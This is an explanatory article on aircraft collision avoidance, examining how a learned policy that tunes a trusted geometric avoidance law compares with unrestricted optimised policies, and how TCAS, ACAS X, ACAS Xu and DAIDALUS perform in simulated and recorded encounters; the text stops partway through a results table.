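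The collision weight λ sets how much risk justifies a deviation. If each step lasts one second, a straight flight to a goal 1,000 m away takes about 33 seconds and earns 67 points. An NMAC after 11 seconds ends the encounter with −11 − λ points, which is λ + 78 lower than the score for arriving safely. If we ignore the extra flying time, the ownship should accept a 100-point penalty for deviating only if the deviation lowers the probability of an NMAC by more than 100/(λ + 78).

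Sunberg and colleagues ran the restricted policy with six values of λ, from 100 to 31,600. A deviation is worthwhile at λ = 100 only if it lowers the probability of an NMAC by about 56 percentage points. The required reduction falls to about 9 points at λ = 1,000 and 0.3 points at λ = 31,600. They suggest choosing λ by the risk ratio that the resulting policy achieves, and do not try to estimate the real harm of an NMAC.

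### Learning what each state is worth

Sunberg and colleagues approximate the value function with a weighted sum:

V(s) ≈ θ₁β₁(s) + θ₂β₂(s) + … + θ₁₈₁₃β₁₈₁₃(s).

Each β is a feature, a number calculated directly from the state s, and each θ is a learned weight.

Most of the features come from grids. In a made-up example, a grid has points at 400 m and 600 m from the intruder, with learned values of −300 and −100. A state at 450 m is closer to the first point, so its two features are 0.75 and 0.25 and its estimated value is −250. All the other grid features are zero, so each weight affects only the states near its grid point.

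One grid over all six coordinates would be far too large, so the researchers used two small ones. The intruder grid has three coordinates: the distance between the aircraft, the ownship's bearing as seen from the intruder, and the difference between their headings. The goal grid has two: the distance to the goal and the angle between the goal and the ownship's heading. The other four features are an indicator for an NMAC, an indicator for reaching the goal, the distance to the goal, and a constant.

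Adding the two grids together keeps the number of weights down, but it means that an intruder in a given relative position changes the value by the same amount wherever the goal is. In reality, an intruder to the left matters more if the goal is also to the left.

The computer improves the weights in 35 rounds of value iteration. Each round applies the rule

new V(s) = the largest value, over all D, of [R(s, D) + average old V(next state)].

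The computer does this for 10,000 randomly chosen states. It moves any state that falls within a grid to the nearest grid point, because fitting a smooth formula around a sharp change can otherwise create false ripples. For each state and each D, it calculates the ownship's next position once and combines it with 20 random intruder moves to get the average. It then uses least squares to find the weights that bring the formula closest to all 10,000 results.

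Each round takes a million evaluations of the old formula. If the values start at zero, each round extends the calculation one step into the future. With one-second steps, 35 rounds cover 35 seconds, slightly longer than a straight flight to the goal.

With a much shorter formula, such as one that uses only a few distances, angles and their squares, value iteration may fail to converge, meaning that the estimates never settle however many rounds the computer runs. This can happen because such features are global, so changing one weight changes the value of nearly every state.

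Boyan and Moore, in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, show how this can happen even in a very simple problem. A point moves around a square in short steps, each with a penalty of 0.5, to reach the region at the top right corner. The true remaining penalty falls evenly from 20 at the opposite corner to 0 at the goal, and a quadratic formula can represent that exactly. But in the early rounds, the estimates account for only a few steps ahead, so they are flat across most of the square and drop sharply near the goal.

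A quadratic can't fit that shape. When it bends down towards the goal, it also dips too low at the opposite corner. In the next round, the computer treats the dip as a good place to go and lowers its estimates nearby as well, so the error grows with each round. The resulting policy leads away from the goal.

Grid features limit this kind of damage, since an error at one point directly affects only nearby states, but they don't rule it out. When Boyan and Moore added two puddles to the square, with a penalty for crossing them, a method that fits values locally diverged too.

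Gordon (1995), in *Stable Function Approximation in Dynamic Programming*, proved convergence for a class of methods that includes k-nearest-neighbour, which estimates a value by averaging the nearest samples. Averaging can't magnify an error because an average always lies within the range of its inputs. Sunberg and colleagues fit the sum of two grids by least squares, which is not a pure average, and they stop after a fixed number of rounds without proving that the weights have settled.

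### Choosing D in flight

The learned values measure how good each state is, but the ownship still has to use them to choose D. On the ground, Sunberg and colleagues average the results of random intruder turns, so the ownship does not have to simulate those turns for each D during the flight.

Each final value belongs to a post-decision state, which describes the encounter after the ownship has moved but before the intruder has. This state combines the ownship's position one step ahead with the intruder's present position. After the 35 rounds, the computer samples 50,000 such states, simulates 20 intruder moves from each and fits a new set of 1,813 weights to the average values.

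In flight, the ownship runs the trusted law once for each of the five values of D and calculates where each resulting heading would take it in one step. It then evaluates the new formula at those five post-decision states and uses the D that gives the highest result, or the smallest tied D if there is a tie. The procedure uses no random numbers, so the same encounter state always produces the same D.

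In the example, a D of 152 m keeps the ownship straight, and 229 m turns it 10 degrees. The three larger values require turns of 20, 50 and 90 degrees, but the aircraft can turn only about 19 degrees in one second. If its controller turns as hard as the bank limit allows, all three lead to the same post-decision state. The policy then has only three distinct options for that second, and if the hard turn is best, it will set D to 305 m. Choosing 305 m instead of 610 m starts to make a difference a second later, when the smaller value would let the ownship stop turning.

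Different values of D are often equally good. Sunberg and colleagues plot the chosen D for an ownship that points north, with the intruder at a fixed position and flying south-east. D is 152 m over most of the map, where the ownship is in no danger and a larger D would change nothing. D is higher in front of the intruder and to the south of it, but a narrow band through the middle of this region is also 152 m because all five values of D lead to equally good post-decision states there. A low D therefore doesn't always mean that the policy's estimated risk is low.

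A more common method is to learn a value for every combination of state and action. With exact values, both methods would lead to the same choices. With approximate ones, Sunberg and colleagues expect post-decision values to be more robust, because the formula has to cover only states, not every pairing of a state with a D. They use ordinary states during the 35 rounds because post-decision states would need more simulation.

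In the published formulas, the value of a post-decision state excludes the 100-point penalty for a deviation that the current choice causes, and the rule for choosing D doesn't add it back. The list of features also omits the flag that records an earlier deviation. Without the penalty and the flag, the ownship's choices would not fully match the reward it is supposed to maximise, though the researchers' code may include both.

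### Why the learning happens before the flight

The ownship could instead search for the best D during flight. Monte Carlo tree search, for example, simulates many random futures from the current state and mostly explores the promising ones. It would need no formula for the whole state space. But Sunberg and colleagues expected it to need a lot of onboard computing power, and its use of pseudo-random numbers would make the software hard to certify.

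The policy is learned before flight, so the aircraft carries only a small program containing the trusted law, the equations for the ownship's motion and the final weights. At eight bytes each, the weights would fit in less than 15 kilobytes. Each decision takes a small, fixed amount of computation.

Sunberg (2018), in the Stanford doctoral dissertation *Safety and efficiency in autonomous vehicles through planning with uncertainty*, places the method within the broader question of how pseudo-random approximate algorithms can be combined with trusted deterministic ones to make the whole system more reliable and easier to certify. In the aircraft, the approximate algorithm can misjudge how much separation an encounter needs. The aircraft may then turn needlessly or leave too little margin against an intruder that manoeuvres, but the deterministic law still calculates the heading and applies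 the minimum D.

The random search can also run during flight. *Efficiency and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles through Planning with Uncertainty (Thesis Summary)* (Sunberg, 2020) also describes a car that changes lanes on a crowded motorway, using variants of Monte Carlo tree search with an added constraint that prevents crashes. For aircraft with noisy sensors, Sunberg and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement in which a random search method sets the parameters of a trusted law. They consider the same method hard to certify if it controls the aircraft directly.

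### Other laws with adjustable settings

A policy could also adjust settings other than D. *Improving Algorithm Conflict Resolution Manoeuvres with Reinforcement Learning* (Ribeiro, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra, 2022) applies this approach to dense drone traffic. A geometric law predicts where two drones will be closest and finds the smallest change of velocity that keeps them 50 m apart. A learned policy decides how far ahead the law should look, from 0 to 600 seconds, and which of heading, speed and height it may change.

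The researchers kept the geometric law because, in their earlier work, a learned policy that chose the whole manoeuvre prevented fewer losses of separation in heavy traffic than the law did. They concluded that learning a complete manoeuvre from scratch was impractical and that a policy would do better by improving a law that already worked.

The policy was trained in a simulated area of 144 square nautical miles with 576 drones in the air at once, then tested with between 288 and 863. At every density, it led to fewer losses of separation than the same avoidance law with a fixed look-ahead of 300 seconds and every type of manoeuvre switched on. When the policy let drones climb or descend, its look-ahead averaged 137 seconds, compared with 512 seconds when it used only heading and speed. All the drones started at the same height, so climbing or descending took them out of the traffic quickly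 and could wait until later.

The drones also had more predicted conflicts and flew further. The longer look-ahead times made them manoeuvre more often, which put them in the way of other drones. The reward counted only losses of separation, so it did not directly penalise detours. Sunberg and colleagues' reward discourages detours by penalising deviation and time.

Ribeiro and colleagues' policy may also choose a look-ahead so short that the law doesn't respond to a conflict. In some of their training encounters, the adjusted law didn't manoeuvre when the fixed one would have. That can be sensible, because a drone that ignores distant traffic can concentrate on the nearest threat. But it means the range of settings doesn't guarantee a minimum level of protection, whereas the lower limit on D does for an intruder that flies straight.

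More recent work brings the adjustable quantities into the safety proof. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* gives the example of a train that must stop before a given point although the exact strength of its brakes is unknown. The controller starts with a cautious estimate and improves it from measurements during the journey. Suppose the train is travelling at 20 m/s. With a guaranteed deceleration of only 0.5 m/s², the controller must allow 400 m to stop. Once measurements raise the guaranteed deceleration to 0.8 m/s², it needs only 250 m, so it can start braking later.

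The proof covers every value the estimate may take, and the framework requires that better information never make a safe state unsafe. No such rule limits changes to D. The policy can raise D from 152 m to 610 m during an encounter, when there may no longer be a heading that achieves 610 m. A certificate for each fixed value of D therefore does not by itself cover a policy that keeps changing D.

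## What did the restriction cost in encounter simulations?

The trusted law keeps the learned policy from flying some headings that would have suited it better, and the cost shows up as extra turns. To measure it, Sunberg and colleagues flew three systems through the same simulated encounters:

- the trusted law with a fixed D of 250, 300, 350, 400 or 500 m
- the trusted law with a learned policy setting D at every step
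- a directly optimised policy that picks the bank angle itself, with no trusted law

The third system could fly level or bank 22.5 or 45 degrees to either side. At 30 metres per second, these banks give turn rates of about 8 and 19 degrees per second. The system learned by the same method and with the same kind of reward as the policy that sets D, so the restriction should account for most of the difference between the two.

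### The simulated encounters

The ownship always starts by flying north at 30 metres per second towards a goal 1,000 m away. The intruder flies at 60 metres per second. It starts between 800 and 1,500 m from a point that lies 500 m north and 500 m east of the ownship, and its first heading is within 135 degrees of the direction to that point. Many intruders therefore begin by flying away, which helps explain why most encounters are harmless.

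At each one-second step, the intruder turns at a random rate with a standard deviation of 10 degrees per second. An aeroplane at the intruder's speed has to bank about 47 degrees to turn that fast. The simulated intruder exceeds this rate about a third of the time and often turns back the other way a second later, which no real pilot does. The random turns represent everything the ownship doesn't know about the pilot's plans. After ten steps, the intruder's heading has a standard deviation of about 32 degrees.

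### Why there were two test sets

Sunberg and colleagues counted deviations in 10,000 random encounters, 1,009 of which would have ended in an NMAC if the ownship had flown straight to its goal. They measured the risk ratio on a second set of 10,000, drawn the same way but limited to encounters that would end in an NMAC without avoidance. At the rate seen in the first set, collecting these would take about 99,000 draws.

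The 10,000 encounters in the second set are constructed to end in an NMAC without the system, so the risk ratio is the fraction that still do when the system is on. If 500 do, the ratio is 5%.

The extra draws make the estimated risk ratio more precise. The standard error of a proportion p measured in n encounters is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a risk ratio of 5% and 10,000 encounters, the standard error is 0.22 percentage points, so the true value probably lies between 4.6% and 5.4%. With only the 1,009 dangerous encounters of the first set, the standard error would be 0.69 points and the range 3.7% to 6.3%.

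But this shortcut leaves out NMACs the system causes. An encounter that would have been harmless can't enter the second set, even if the ownship turns into the intruder's path. Such cases made up more than half of the collisions that remained under the simpler of Callari and colleagues' two rules. Here, the first set contains 8,991 harmless encounters, and causing an NMAC in ten of them would add about one percentage point to the risk ratio over all encounters (10/1,009). Sunberg and colleagues don't report how many NMACs their system caused, so their 5% covers only encounters that would have ended in an NMAC without it. A system that turns more often has more chances to cause an NMAC, so the omission probably favors the more conservative systems.

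Some NMACs in the second set may also have been impossible to avoid. The published ranges allow an intruder to start only 93 m from the ownship, inside the 152 m NMAC radius. If the researchers kept such starts and spread the starting points evenly over the ring, the starts inside the radius would account for about 2% of the dangerous encounters. Every system would then have a risk ratio of at least about 2%, however often it turned.

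### The price of trust

At a risk ratio of 5%, the system with a learned D deviated in about 10% fewer encounters than the one with a fixed D. It still deviated in about 18% more than the directly optimised policy, and the fixed-D system in 31% more. The three figures agree with one another. If the directly optimised policy deviates 100 times, the others deviate 118 and 131 times, and 118 is 9.9% less than 131. (Equivalently, 1.31/1.18 = 1.11, so the fixed law deviates 11% more often than the learned one.)

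Sunberg and colleagues call the excess over the directly optimised policy the price of using a trusted law. As a formula, the price at a given risk ratio is

price = (deviations with the trusted law / deviations without it) − 1,

with both systems set to reach that risk ratio. Learning D lowered the price from 31% to 18%, which removes about two-fifths of it. An operator can weigh such a number against the cost of getting an unrestricted policy approved. It applies only at the chosen risk ratio, though, and the researchers give it only for 5%.

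They don't state the number of deviations behind these percentages, but their graph spans 2,500 to 5,500 per 10,000 encounters. Suppose the directly optimised policy deviated in 3,000. To reach a risk ratio of 5%, each system has to turn in at least 959 of the 1,009 dangerous encounters, and the remaining deviations are nearly all needless:

| System | Deviations | Deviations beyond the necessary 959 |
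|---|---|---|
| Directly optimised | 3,000 | 2,041 |
| Trusted law, learned D | 3,540 | 2,581 |
| Trusted law, fixed D | 3,930 | 2,971 |

The increase is larger when only needless turns are counted, at about 26% for the learned D and 46% for the fixed one. Even the directly optimised policy makes about two needless turns for every necessary one, and the fixed-D system makes about three. Most of the conservatism in this example therefore comes from the intruder's unpredictability, and the trusted law adds to it.

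### Why the trusted law turns too often

Sunberg and colleagues say only that the directly optimised policy isn't limited to paths that the trusted law considers safe. The restriction rules out, for example, flying straight for a few more seconds to see what the intruder does.

For example, an intruder 1,500 m ahead and flying straight at the ownship has a predicted miss distance of zero. Even the smallest D, 152 m, therefore requires an immediate turn of about 18 degrees, and the encounter counts as a deviation. But the aircraft would not meet for almost 17 seconds. By then, the intruder's random turns will have given its sideways position a standard deviation of roughly 350 m, so it will probably miss by more than 152 m even if the ownship does nothing.

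The directly optimised policy could hold its course for ten seconds, then make a hard right-angle turn and still pass 180 m from an intruder that had flown straight. Waiting is somewhat risky because the intruder may swerve towards the ownship at the last moment, but it avoids a deviation whenever the conflict disappears on its own.

The policy that sets D can wait only if the predicted miss distance is already at least 152 m, while a law with D fixed at 350 m can wait only if that distance is at least 350 m. This difference probably explains much of the gain from learning.

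If this explanation is right, the performance lost to the restriction depends heavily on how erratically the intruder flies. If the intruder never turned, a fixed D slightly above 152 m would make the ownship turn in almost exactly the encounters that required it. A learned policy would then have hardly any needless turns to remove, and the loss would be close to zero. The steep random turns in this encounter model make waiting unusually valuable, so they probably increase the loss.

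It also suggests a change to the Sunberg law. Ribeiro and colleagues' geometric law ignores conflicts beyond its look-ahead time. A similar limit would let the ownship wait while the intruder was far away, and a designer could set it long enough to leave time for a full turn. The restriction would probably reduce performance less, but someone would have to prove that the ownship could always still make the later turn.

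### How precise is the 18%?

If the curves ran from one corner of the published graph to the other, lowering the risk ratio by one point would take about 250 more deviations, so the risk ratio's standard error of 0.22 points would correspond to about 55 deviations. Counting deviations in 10,000 encounters adds a standard error of nearly 50 deviations.

With the counts in the table, these errors combine to give a standard error of three or four percentage points for the 18% penalty and about 2.5 points for the 10% reduction. Both standard errors treat the systems' errors as independent, but the systems faced the same encounters with the same random turns, so part of the error cancels and the real uncertainty is smaller. Chance in the test encounters is therefore unlikely to have changed the ranking, but it could have moved the penalty by several points.

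Interpolation adds an error that is harder to estimate. The researchers ran each system at five or six settings and interpolated between them to get the 5% figures. A curve of risk against deviations usually bows downward, because each further reduction in risk requires more deviations than the last. A straight line between two points on such a curve lies above it, so it overstates the deviations. The error grows with the gap between the points. For the learned D, each collision weight λ was about 3.2 times the one before, while for the directly optimised policy the steps were never larger than 1.7 times. If the points on the graph were also further apart for the learned D, interpolation overstated how many more deviations it needed than the directly optimised policy.

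The policy that sets D also trained on less data, with 10,000 sampled states in each round of value iteration compared with 50,000 for the directly optimised policy. If both fitted the same 1,813 weights, that is about 5.5 states per weight compared with 28. The researchers don't explain the difference. Bank angles may be harder to learn than D, since the trusted law turns even a poor choice of D into a reasonable heading. But if the policy that sets D would have improved with 50,000 states, part of the 18% is due to the smaller sample rather than the restriction.

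Training details can have an effect this large. In *UAV Collision Avoidance Policy Optimization with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfe trained neural networks to choose turns for an unmanned aircraft. Randomly switching off 1% of a network's units during training, a common way to stop it from fitting noise, cut the share of encounters with an alert from 55% to 49%. It also lowered the estimated NMAC rate. This single training setting reduced alerts by 12%, slightly more than the 10% that Sunberg and colleagues gained by learning D.

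The performance loss from the restriction would be larger when measured against a stronger unrestricted policy. The unrestricted policy tested chose among only five bank angles and relied on a value function that treats the goal and the intruder separately. A perfect unrestricted policy with equally fine control could copy any path the restricted one flies, so the restricted policy can't outperform it.

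Restricting a policy can improve its measured performance if the unrestricted policy is hard enough to learn. Ribeiro, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra (2022), in *Distributed Conflict Resolution at High Traffic Densities with Reinforcement Learning*, describe an earlier experiment in which their learned policy did worse than a geometric law in dense traffic. Restricting the policy to that law would have improved the results there. In lighter traffic, the learned policy had an advantage because it dealt in time with some severe conflicts that the law responded to too late.

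### What other conditions would do to the price

Both learned policies were trained and tested against the same kind of intruder, so each had learned how often a predicted conflict with that intruder disappears by itself. A real pilot may fly straight for minutes. Against that pilot, a directly optimised policy that had learned to wait would make more last-moment turns, while the restricted policy would turn early. The restriction's measured disadvantage could then shrink or even become an advantage, and protection against a wrong intruder model is a large part of the restriction's purpose. If the pilot instead made a long, steady turn towards the ownship, the trusted law would also be wrong, because it assumes straight flight.

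Researchers knew about this weakness of optimised systems before 2016. *Robustness of optimized collision avoidance logic to modeling errors* (2010) examines it as a possible source of failures in service. In *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer describe an airliner system optimised for pilots who always respond to an alert in the same way. The system can be less safe when real pilots respond differently. Wulfe tested for this weakness by training policies on simple simulated flight paths and evaluating them on 10,000 encounters from a statistical model of real flights. The same test on the three Sunberg systems would show how much of the 18% remains when the intruder flies differently.

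The simulations assumed perfect sensing, so they probably underestimate how many extra deviations the restriction causes. An error of 5 degrees in the intruder's measured heading shifts its predicted position by 87 m after 1,000 m of flight. If the true miss distance is 230 m, the trusted law may calculate 143 m and order a turn, and one such reading is enough to count as a deviation. An unrestricted policy trained on noisy readings could learn to ignore a single bad one. Rahman, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra studied this effect for straight-line predictions like those of the trusted law in *Uncertainty quantification on state-based conflict detection and resolution algorithms*. With realistic errors in position and velocity, the law can detect a given conflict only with some probability.

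Averaging several readings would help somewhat. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, a shield that averages n independent measurements reduces the margin it needs for noise by a factor of √n, so four readings halve it, but the shield also has to allow for changes since the older readings. In the Sunberg encounters, the intruder's heading typically changes by 10 degrees in a second, so a reading from one second ago is typically less accurate than a fresh one with a 5-degree error.

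Studies in this field often leave out sensor errors. In *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems*, Stroeve finds that validation studies have relied on large sets of fast simulations and paid limited attention to sensor errors and differences between pilots.

Sunberg and colleagues' intruder also never reacts to the ownship. If it had its own avoidance system, it would resolve some conflicts itself. This would most help an ownship that can wait before maneuvering, so the unrestricted policy's advantage over the restricted one would grow. If both aircraft waited for each other, however, the unrestricted policy would lose some of that advantage. In *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2026), two fleets with learned policies had fewer NMACs in nearly all categories than two fleets that followed rules. A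 learned fleet and a rule-following fleet were safer together than two learned ones, but less efficient. The effect of the restriction measured against one kind of traffic may therefore be wrong for another.

With more intruders, the trusted law would have fewer headings that clear all of them, so the restriction would tend to reduce performance more. More intruders also make an unrestricted policy harder to learn. Li, Egorov and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Optimizing Collision Avoidance in Dense Airspace using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, addressed this by building on a policy for two aircraft. Their system scores each turn against every intruder separately and keeps the worst score. A neural network then adds a learned correction for the traffic as a whole. The corrected system was more efficient in dense traffic than the uncorrected methods while staying very safe. It is not limited to trusted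 actions, so it is closer to the directly optimised policy than to the restricted one. Its results suggest that an unrestricted policy can also do better when it starts from a working policy.

Letting the aircraft climb, descend or change speed would give every system more ways to resolve a conflict. If only the unrestricted policy could use these maneuvers, the restriction would sacrifice more performance. If the trusted law could use them too, the performance loss might grow or shrink. Real aircraft also need time to roll into a turn, whereas the simulated ownship banks instantly. A slower roll would increase the difference between the path flown and the trusted law's predictions, which assume an instant change of heading. The learned policy could partly compensate by choosing a larger D, but this would lead to more turns.

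### Later experiments

Nobody appears to have published a replication, although Sunberg and colleagues released their simulation code. They left sensor noise, several intruders and intruders with their own avoidance systems for future work.

Ribeiro and colleagues' dense-traffic experiment, in which a learned policy adjusts the settings of a geometric law, comes closest to an independent check. The policy chose longer look-ahead times on average than the ordinary law's fixed 300 seconds, so a better fixed value might have explained its success. But when the researchers gave the ordinary law the policy's average look-ahead times, it did no better than before. The improvement came from changing the settings to suit each conflict, which agrees with Sunberg and colleagues' finding that a varying D beats a fixed one. Ribeiro and colleagues didn't fly an unrestricted policy through the same traffic,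 so their results give no second estimate of how much the restriction reduces performance.

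## How do rule-based and optimised systems compare on realistic traffic?

In Sunberg and colleagues' simulations, the intruder swerved at random every second, which probably caused much of the gap between their systems. Engineers test airliner collision avoidance on simulated traffic based on radar recordings instead. On such traffic, the optimised system ACAS X had a lower collision risk than the rule-based TCAS and gave far fewer alerts. The evidence for unmanned aircraft is more limited, and in one large simulation comparing the two approaches, the rule-based system did better on most measures.

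### Traffic built from radar recordings

Near-collisions are too rare for engineers to rely on replaying recorded ones, so they build an encounter model, a probability model that can generate any number of new encounters resembling real traffic. Katz and colleagues describe the US models used for ACAS X, which come from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. Engineers searched the tracks for aircraft that came close to each other, extracted values such as altitude and speed, and fitted a probability distribution to those values.

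These quantities depend on one another. Aircraft at high altitude tend to fly faster, so drawing altitude and speed separately would produce airliners flying implausibly slowly at 35,000 ft. A Bayesian network stores such dependencies in small tables, each giving the probabilities of one quantity for every combination of the few others that directly influence it. Suppose there are seven quantities, each divided into ten ranges. A single table covering every combination would need ten million entries, far too many to estimate from the data. If each quantity depends directly on at most two others, seven tables of at most 1,000 entries each are enough.

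To generate an encounter, the computer first draws a starting state from one network, for example by choosing an altitude and then a speed using the probabilities for that altitude. A second network, called a dynamic Bayesian network, gives the probabilities for the next time step based on the current one, so a turning aircraft can keep turning. Whether the 2016 intruder turned at each step did not depend on whether it was already turning.

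Correlated models cover encounters between aircraft that have transponders and talk to air traffic control. They generate the two tracks jointly because a controller's decision can affect both, as when a controller sees two aircraft converging and tells one to level off 1,000 ft above the other. Uncorrelated models cover pilots who fly by sight with no controller coordinating them, so these models generate each track independently and then combine the two. Engineers have built uncorrelated models for small drones, air-ambulance helicopters, gliders and balloons, among others. They rely on expert judgement when there is too little data on a new kind of aircraft.

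Which system looks safer can depend on the choice of encounter model. Suppose system A fails to prevent 2% of NMACs when the intruder flies steadily and 10% when it manoeuvres late, while system B fails to prevent 4% and 5% respectively. If nine in ten encounters are steady, A has the lower risk ratio, at 2.8% against 4.1%. If only half are steady, B has the lower ratio, at 4.5% against 6%.

Recorded traffic also contains the effects of existing avoidance systems. For its *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022), EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, adapted the US correlated model using more than 12 million flight hours of European radar data. Some of the recorded pilots had received TCAS advisories, so EUROCONTROL removed their effects before fitting the model. Otherwise, the simulated flights without an avoidance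 system would have included manoeuvres prompted by TCAS.

### TCAS projects one future

TCAS projects the paths of both aircraft as if they will keep their present velocity. It estimates how soon they will meet by dividing the distance between them by their closing speed. Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues (2010) call this time the range tau in *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*. At a distance of 20,000 ft and a closing speed of 800 ft/s, the range tau is 25 seconds. A similar division gives the time until the aircraft reach the same height. TCAS issues an advisory when the projected times and separations fall below set thresholds.

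To choose the advisory, TCAS projects a standard climb and a standard descent, each beginning after a five-second pilot delay, and picks the direction that gives more vertical separation. It then selects the mildest advisory in that direction that achieves the required separation. In an example from Katz and colleagues, the requirement is 400 ft and the chosen direction is down. Limiting the climb to 500 ft/min or stopping it would not give enough separation, but descending at 1,500 ft/min would, so TCAS orders that descent rather than the stronger one at 2,500 ft/min.

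Many more rules decide when to strengthen, weaken or reverse an advisory, and Kochenderfer and colleagues write that nobody remembers the justification for some of them. Changing the rules is slow. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013) report in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* that the current version, 7.1, made only a few changes but took nearly six years to develop and validate.

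### ACAS X averages over many futures

ACAS X replaces most of the rules with a table that gives a cost for every advisory in every state. For vertical advisories, five quantities define the state: the height difference, the two aircraft's vertical speeds, the previous advisory, and the time until they lose horizontal separation. Using that time in place of all the horizontal coordinates keeps the table small enough to compute.

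Dynamic programming calculates the penalties in the table. An NMAC carries a large penalty, while issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory carries a smaller one. In the model, the intruder accelerates at random and the pilot takes a random time to respond, so each entry is an average over many possible futures.

In flight, the sensors never give the state exactly. ACAS X represents what it knows as a set of possible states with probabilities, called a belief state, and averages the table's costs over them. Here is a made-up example in which the intruder is either slightly above the ownship or slightly below it:

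| Advisory | Cost if intruder is above | Cost if intruder is below | Average at 60% above | Average at 90% above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 50 | 5 | 32 | 45.5 |
| Descend | 5 | 50 | 23 | 9.5 |
| None yet | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

At 60% the optimal choice is to wait, and at 90% it is to descend. A system that used only the most likely position would command a descent in both cases.

Some requirements are hard to build into the MDP, so ACAS X adds further costs after the lookup. These online costs discourage descents near the ground, for instance, and stop two aircraft from choosing clashing manoeuvres. One aircraft chooses first and sends the other a message such as "Do Not Climb". The receiving aircraft's ACAS X then adds a large cost to every climb.

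Holland and colleagues also had to forbid repeated reversals in the main cost function. In one encounter, an early version of ACAS X reversed its advice ten times within 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. They gave every reversal after the first an infinite cost, so the system can no longer select a second one.

These prohibitions restrict ACAS X, an optimised system, much as the trusted law restricts the policy in the 2016 experiment. But ACAS X may choose any advisory its designers have not ruled out, whereas the 2016 policy can choose only from the few headings the trusted law returns. The prohibitions come from engineers' judgement and pilots' preferences, and nobody has to prove that the remaining advisories are safe.

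### Collision risk and alerts on airliners

Holland and colleagues tested TCAS and ACAS X on the same millions of encounters drawn from the US model, with standard sensor noise and pilot delays added. The risk ratio was 3.60% with TCAS and 1.48% with ACAS X, which is 59% lower.

They also separated the NMACs that each system caused from those it failed to prevent. With TCAS, the two figures were 1.62% and 1.90%, which add up to slightly less than the published total. With ACAS X, they were 0.81% and 0.67%, so more than half of the remaining risk came from the system's own advice. The 2016 risk ratio leaves out NMACs that the system causes.

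Holland and colleagues replayed more than 100,000 real TCAS encounters from 21 busy areas around US airports. Roughly half of the TCAS alerts in those areas occur when an aircraft under air traffic control passes one flying by sight at the normal vertical spacing of 500 ft. If both are level and meet head-on at that spacing, TCAS always alerts, about 26 seconds ahead, and ACAS X gives no alert. Across all the 500 ft encounters, ACAS X gave 67% fewer alerts than TCAS. The overall reduction was 59% according to the paper's summary and 50% according to its main text. Orders to climb or descend, which disrupt a flight most, fell by 28%.

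These recordings come from a monitoring programme that collects encounters in which TCAS issued an advisory, so they may omit some in which only ACAS X would have issued one. That would exaggerate the reduction. EUROCONTROL used recorded encounters in which either system issued an advisory, along with simulated ones, and still found about 60% fewer advisories with ACAS X.

EUROCONTROL's safety results favour ACAS X less strongly. ACAS X adds between 16% and 24% to the safety benefit of TCAS if pilots follow their advisories, and about 47% if one pilot ignores them. Between 5,000 and 13,500 ft, TCAS was slightly more effective when both aircraft carried an avoidance system, so which system is more effective depends on altitude even within one encounter model.

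The other aircraft's equipment can matter more than the choice between TCAS and ACAS X. Katz and colleagues cite estimates that TCAS cuts collision risk by a factor of about 8 (a risk ratio of 12.5%) if one aircraft carries it, and by a factor of about 62 (1.6%) if both do and their pilots respond.

These results depended on optimisation and a great deal of human judgement, which people expressed as costs rather than rules. The first version of ACAS X that Holland and colleagues evaluated had almost five times as many reversals as TCAS and 54% more advisories to cross the intruder's altitude. The team spent fifteen months examining encounters, changing the costs and solving the problem again. After nine rounds, ACAS X had about two-thirds fewer reversals than TCAS and roughly half as many crossing advisories.

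### DAIDALUS and ACAS Xu on unmanned aircraft

DAIDALUS, NASA's rule-based logic with formally verified algorithms, projects other aircraft along straight lines for up to 180 seconds and shows the remote pilot which headings to avoid. It is designed to keep traffic "well clear", a much larger separation than is needed to avoid an NMAC. Under the standard it follows, two aircraft are no longer well clear when their predicted horizontal miss distance is below 4,000 ft, their height difference is below 450 ft, and the estimated time until they are within 4,000 ft is below 35 seconds. ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for larger unmanned aircraft, also gives well-clear guidance, but its final orders are designed only to prevent an NMAC.

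*Comparative Analysis of ACAS-Xu and DAIDALUS Detect-and-Avoid Systems* (Davies and Wu, 2018) compared the two systems on seven scripted flights between a Predator B drone and a small crewed aircraft. An early version of ACAS Xu gave its first alert about 3 seconds before DAIDALUS on average, and warned against a wider range of headings. Its urgent alert came 10 to 15 seconds after the DAIDALUS warning and covered a range of headings 25 to 35 degrees narrower, which is consistent with the smaller zone ACAS Xu protects at this stage.

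Noise affected DAIDALUS more than ACAS Xu. In six of the flights, the aircraft were about 300 ft apart vertically, and small errors in the intruder's measured vertical speed sometimes put its projected path beyond the 450 ft limit. DAIDALUS then dropped or downgraded its alert until the next reading restored it. ACAS Xu, which works with probabilities, kept its alert on. But in one encounter ACAS Xu marked every heading as unsafe for about 15 seconds without recommending any, and in another it commanded a left turn that grew to 42 degrees and then switched to a 48-degree right turn.

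The flights can't show which system keeps aircraft further apart, because the drone's pilot followed ACAS Xu's guidance in six of them and manoeuvred for neither system in the seventh. Davies and Wu ran DAIDALUS afterwards on the recorded data, so they give no risk ratio.

In *Analyzing the Closed-Loop Performance of Detect-And-Avoid Systems*, Romani de Oliveira, Matsumoto and colleagues (2023) let the system's advice change the aircraft's flight paths and followed every aircraft to its destination. They used ACAS sXu, the version for drones of up to 55 pounds. In each run, four aircraft with the same system crossed an area about 20 km wide at a height of 500 ft. The researchers simulated all 122,416 combinations of starting points and destinations that their rules allowed. This traffic was much denser than an ordinary encounter between two aircraft. Without avoidance, at least one pair came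 within 2,000 ft in 78.5% of the combinations.

DAIDALUS normally aims for 4,000 ft of separation and ACAS sXu for 2,000 ft. The researchers also tried giving the aircraft fixed priorities, so that each ignored traffic ranked below it:

| System and target | Extra fuel | Layouts with a pair within 2,000 ft | Layouts with an aircraft still flying after 1,000 seconds |
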